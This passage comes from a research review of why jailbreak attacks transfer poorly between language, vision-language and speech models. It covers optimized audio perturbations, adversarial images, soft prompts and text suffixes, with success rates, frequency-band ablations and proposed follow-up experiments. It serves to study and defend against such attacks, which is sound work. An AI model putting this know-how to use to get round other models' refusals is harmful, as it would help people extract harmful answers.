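Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish two places where an attacker can intervene. An attack on the input changes something every model receives in the same form, such as the pixels given to a classifier or the words given to a language model. An attack on the representation changes the vectors inside one model. They argue that input attacks can transfer, while representation attacks usually cannot unless the two models' vectors line up. (Isha Gupta was also the first author of *"I am bad"*.)

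Their proof uses two simple networks. The first turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ and reads off an answer with a second vector $w$:

$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x).$$

The other network applies an invertible matrix $Q$ to the representation and compensates for it in the readout:

$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top}w.$$

The changes cancel, so both networks give the same answer to every input, and an input attack transfers perfectly. But if the attacker adds a vector $d$ to the representation itself, the first network's answer changes by $w\cdot d$ and the other's by $w\cdot(Qd)$, which can be completely different. Similarly, if two maps of the same city are printed at different angles, moving two centimetres up from the same house leads to a different place on each map.

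If $Q$ is a random rotation and $d$ is the most damaging vector of its length for the first network, the share of the effect that carries over is

$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^2},\qquad \mathbb{E}[R]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}},$$

where $H$ is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the typical effect is about 1.2% of the original, and half the time it pushes the wrong way. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so the proof illustrates the idea rather than predicting any particular rate.

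They then tested the idea on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the other classifiers as on the one they were made for. Changes to an internal layer mostly worked only on the attacked classifier. A few made at the first layer did transfer, perhaps because the networks had not diverged much by that point.

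For language models, the team optimized a soft prompt, a sequence of 80 vectors that enters the model as if it were words. Success on the attacked model varied a lot between runs, but even strong soft prompts mostly failed on the other models. The soft prompts transferred consistently among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that the team had trained for up to 800 further steps on different data. The average cosine similarity between the internal vectors of any two of these versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models from different developers.

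Another similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, was as high as 0.99 for some pairs of unrelated models. That fits the proof, because this measure ignores rotations, and a rotation is enough to defeat the attack. Predicting transfer from similarity therefore depends on choosing a suitable measure.

### Why audio is a hard case

A recording looks like a shared input, since every model receives the same file. Taken literally, the proof puts optimized audio with the pixel attacks and predicts perfect transfer between speech models that behave identically. But the backbone never receives the waveform. In model $m$, with encoder $E_m$ and adapter $A_m$, a change $\delta$ to the sound reaches the backbone as

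$$\Delta_m = A_m(E_m(x+\delta)) - A_m(E_m(x)).$$

A soft prompt gives both models the same vectors, but a recording produces a different $\Delta_m$ in each, so optimized audio fits neither category in the distinction.

Images have the same ambiguity. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues count an image given to a vision-language model as closer to a representation attack. They argue that text is the backbone's real input, while image vectors act more like a direct change to its internal state. This reasoning may be circular, because they were trying to explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer, and a classification can't explain that if it is based on which attacks transferred.

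A less circular version says that training makes models agree only on ordinary inputs. Developers train adapters so that the backbone understands normal speech, and nothing in that training requires two adapters to treat an unnatural sound alike. For a small change in the direction of the surrogate's gradient, the share of the effect that carries over is roughly

$$\frac{\nabla_t\cdot\nabla_s}{\lVert\nabla_s\rVert^2},$$

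where $\nabla_s$ and $\nabla_t$ are the gradients of the log probability of a compliant opening with respect to the sound, on the surrogate and the target. If the gradients are nearly perpendicular, almost nothing transfers. Anyone with the weights of two continuous models could calculate this without a transfer test, but the transfer studies apparently do not report it. It would be a poor guide to very large changes, such as those in the ten-model test.

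### The parallel with images

The closest parallel is *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), a study of more than 40 open models. The researchers optimized single images to make a model comply with many different written requests. Every image worked on the model it was optimized for, but none worked on unrelated models, even when the two models had the same image encoder or language backbone. Images optimized on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

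To find any transfer, they had to use models that were nearly copies of each other:

| How the target differed from the attacked model | Harmfulness score without attack | Score with the transferred image |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training data, same starting weights | About 15% | 40–60% |
| Three passes through the training data instead of one | About 30% | About 40% |
| Connector trained alone first, same starting weights | Not stated | No transfer |

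On the attacked models, the score was about 87.5%. (A language model judged how harmful and useful each answer was, so these are scores, not success rates.)

The connector passes image features to the language model, like the adapter in a speech model. Training it alone first, which is similar to starting it from different weights, was enough to stop transfer completely. Even an image optimized on eight models closely related to this target failed, although the same procedure worked almost perfectly on the other targets. The four Amazon models in *SpeechGuard* are similar in that they share an encoder but not an adapter.

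Later results qualify the image study. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues optimized text suffixes on pairs of models from Prismatic, the same collection of vision-language models, and tested them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, so strong refusals can't be the main reason the images failed. The team also optimized changes to the connector's output vectors instead of the image, and these changes did transfer. Such vectors are much like a soft prompt, which usually fails to transfer between unrelated models, so this result probably depends on the models having closely related backbones.

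Other researchers have published image attacks that transfer. According to Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, these differ from the failed attacks in at least one way. Some put visible meaning into the image, some only make the output more toxic in general, and some fit the image to a single request. It is unclear which difference matters. Most recordings in the audio transfer tests were also made for a single request, which might be why audio has transferred somewhat better than the images Schaeffer and colleagues tested. The recording also contains the harmful request as speech, so a target that understands the speech already has the request, and the perturbation only has to overcome the refusal.

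### Do the perturbations contain words?

The leading account somewhat supports the idea that hidden words, like those Whisper transcribed from sounds optimized on SALMONN, could help an attack transfer, because the models interpret ordinary speech similarly. In the extreme case, a system transcribes speech before passing it to a language model, so a perturbation can act only by changing the transcript.

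Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins logged the transcript during optimization. An ordinary question about a mountain changed, one or two words at a time, into a sentence about hate. In some runs, jailbreak success peaked when the transcript was most offensive. SALMONN's other encoder, BEATs, began to rank "speech" among its top labels for a music clip.

This is weaker evidence of shared content than it looks. Whisper is one of SALMONN's own encoders, so the transcript shows what the surrogate's encoder picks up, and a different encoder might pick up only noise. The audio was also optimized to reproduce 66 derogatory sentences, so hostile words are a likely by-product. An attack optimized for a polite, compliant opening may not produce any.

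Apparently nobody has tested whether recordings with intelligible added words transfer better. For a first attempt, researchers could transcribe existing transfer recordings with a speech recognizer unrelated to the surrogate, then compare the transfer rates of those with and without such words. They could also have a speech synthesizer read the words aloud. If the plain reading worked as well as the optimized sound, the attack would be a spoken text attack.

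Spoken, readable jailbreaks transferred strongly in Chen, Yu and colleagues' test, which offers some indirect support. But those recordings contained clear speech with a complete argument, and a few half-audible words in a burst of noise may not have the same effect.

### Frequency bands and layers

An attack might also transfer if it relied on a frequency range that matters to every model. Chen, Kim and colleagues looked for such a range in AdvWave-P, a version of AdvWave that adds a limited perturbation to the whole recording. AdvWave-P succeeded on 76.7% of 520 requests on Qwen2-Audio. They split the perturbation into eight frequency bands and removed one band at a time, leaving the underlying speech intact.

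Removing any frequency band sharply reduced the attack's success rate, to 5% without the highest band and 29% without the least important one. But the highest band also contained the most energy, and the ranking of bands by energy nearly matched their ranking by importance (a rank correlation of 0.95). When the team redrew the bands to contain equal energy, success fell to between 7% and 16% whichever band they removed. With 16 equal-energy bands, one narrow band just below 8 kHz stood out, but the team had no matched control for it and drew no conclusion.

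The attack can succeed with only part of the spectrum if the perturbation is optimized under that restriction. In a pilot with 20 requests, new perturbations confined to random halves of the spectrum succeeded 86% of the time on average. Similarly, Wang and colleagues, also working on Qwen2-Audio, reached 82.69% with a perturbation confined to 48 randomly chosen bands out of 128, compared with 92.31% for the bands their method selected. Many different perturbations can evidently break Qwen2-Audio, so there is little reason to expect the one that optimization finds to work on other models too.

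The search for a responsible layer was also inconclusive. Removing a band was more likely to break the attack when it shifted the backbone's vectors further, and this association was stronger in the late layers than at the adapter's output. Copying vectors from successful attacks into runs with a band missing restored 83% of attacks at the adapter's output but none from layer 18 onwards. However, a control band gave much the same pattern, and the copying test covered only 12 requests, so this test does not identify a layer that causes the jailbreak.

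A transfer test between Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni used 50 matched requests and the same clean speech for both models. No band or layer pattern carried over in either direction in the test.

### Results that fit badly

In the ten-model test, the choice of target accounts for most of the variance in transfer rates, and only about 18% is left for specific combinations of surrogate and target and chance together. If the similarity between two models determined which transfers succeed, the specific combination should matter much more. Poorly aligned representations could still explain why the rates are low overall, but they do not explain much of the difference between rates.

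The partial transfer to ICHIGO also fits this account poorly. A perturbation fitted to another model's continuous vectors should mostly get lost when ICHIGO converts the sound into discrete tokens. But audio from all eight surrogates had some success, including those that share neither ICHIGO's backbone nor its encoder's origin. Such uniform results point to something the recordings have in common, such as intelligible requests and heavy distortion. SpeechGPT, the other token-based model, fits the account better.

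Alignment does not easily explain the high transfer rates of Wang and colleagues' perturbation from Qwen2.5-Omni. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so if alignment were the cause, perturbations made on the two targets would probably work well on Qwen2.5-Omni too. Wang and colleagues single out only Qwen2.5-Omni's perturbation as an exception, and suggest that its wider frequency coverage may have helped. A target that is unusually sensitive to sound could also produce a one-way result.

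### Overfitting, distortion and weak refusals

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image jailbreaks may transfer poorly because an image can take so many possible values. A 20-token suffix has at most about $10^{104}$ possible values, while their images have about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$. By the same count, half a minute of audio stored with 16 bits per sample has about $10^{2{,}300{,}000}$. Limiting each sample to a hundredth of its range would reduce that exponent by only about 40%. With so many possibilities, an optimizer can easily find a solution that depends on quirks of the surrogate model. This would also explain why breaking eight vision-language models at once took no more steps than breaking one.

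The large number of possible inputs can't alone explain the weak transfer, though. The classifiers in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* took small images with 3,072 values each, which still allow vastly more possibilities than a suffix, yet pixel attacks on them transferred well. Overfitting seems to reduce transfer mainly when models also disagree about unusual inputs, so it adds to the leading explanation more than it competes with it.

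Hussain and colleagues provide evidence of overfitting within a single model, which differences between models cannot explain. They optimized one perturbation on a set of everyday video clips to disrupt VideoLLaMA2's audio encoder. It changed 89% of the model's correct answers about similar clips but only 13% of those about musical performances. A second perturbation, optimized on musical performances, changed 89% of correct answers about music but only 2% of those about the everyday clips. The first perturbation did reach 57% on a third dataset. None of these attacks had to overcome a refusal, so jailbreaks may behave differently.

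An overfitted attack should also be fragile. Faint noise stopped most of the *SpeechGuard* recordings from working even on the models they were optimized for. But Wang and colleagues' perturbation for Qwen2-Audio kept almost all of its success under added noise (91.35%), and fell to 56.73% only when they smoothed the signal. Their perturbations still transferred poorly in most combinations, so an attack can transfer poorly without being fragile under noise.

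Distortion mainly explains the successes. If damaged audio breaks some refusals by itself, the measured rates overstate how well the optimized part of the attack transfers. Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins asked SALMONN 20 simple reasoning questions while playing the optimized audio. Its accuracy had little relation to how well the audio broke refusals, so general confusion was probably not the cause on that model. Running the same test on a target model, with audio optimized on another model, would show whether transferred successes come with a general loss of ability. The closest existing evidence is the transcription test for the Qwen2.5-Omni perturbation, in which both targets got much worse.

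Weak refusals can explain why successes cluster on certain targets, but a model's refusals may be weak because they are infrequent or because they are easy to overturn. In Chen, Kim and colleagues' test, LLaMA-Omni refused less often than Qwen2-Audio, answering 41% of the plain requests compared with under 1%. Yet audio optimized directly on each model raised the rate only to 61% for LLaMA-Omni, compared with 77% for Qwen2-Audio. Chen and colleagues had attributed LLaMA-Omni's resistance to the strict safety training of its Llama backbone. That may be true of the requests it still refuses, but it fits poorly with how many plain requests the model answers.

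Passing vectors between models could help separate these explanations. Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio both have a Qwen-7B backbone, so their adapters should produce vectors of the same size. Researchers could take the vectors that one model computes from an optimized recording and feed them directly into the other's backbone. If this worked where playing the recording had failed, the encoder and adapter would explain the failed transfer. If it also failed, the cause would more likely be how further training changed the backbones or how strongly the target model tends to refuse.
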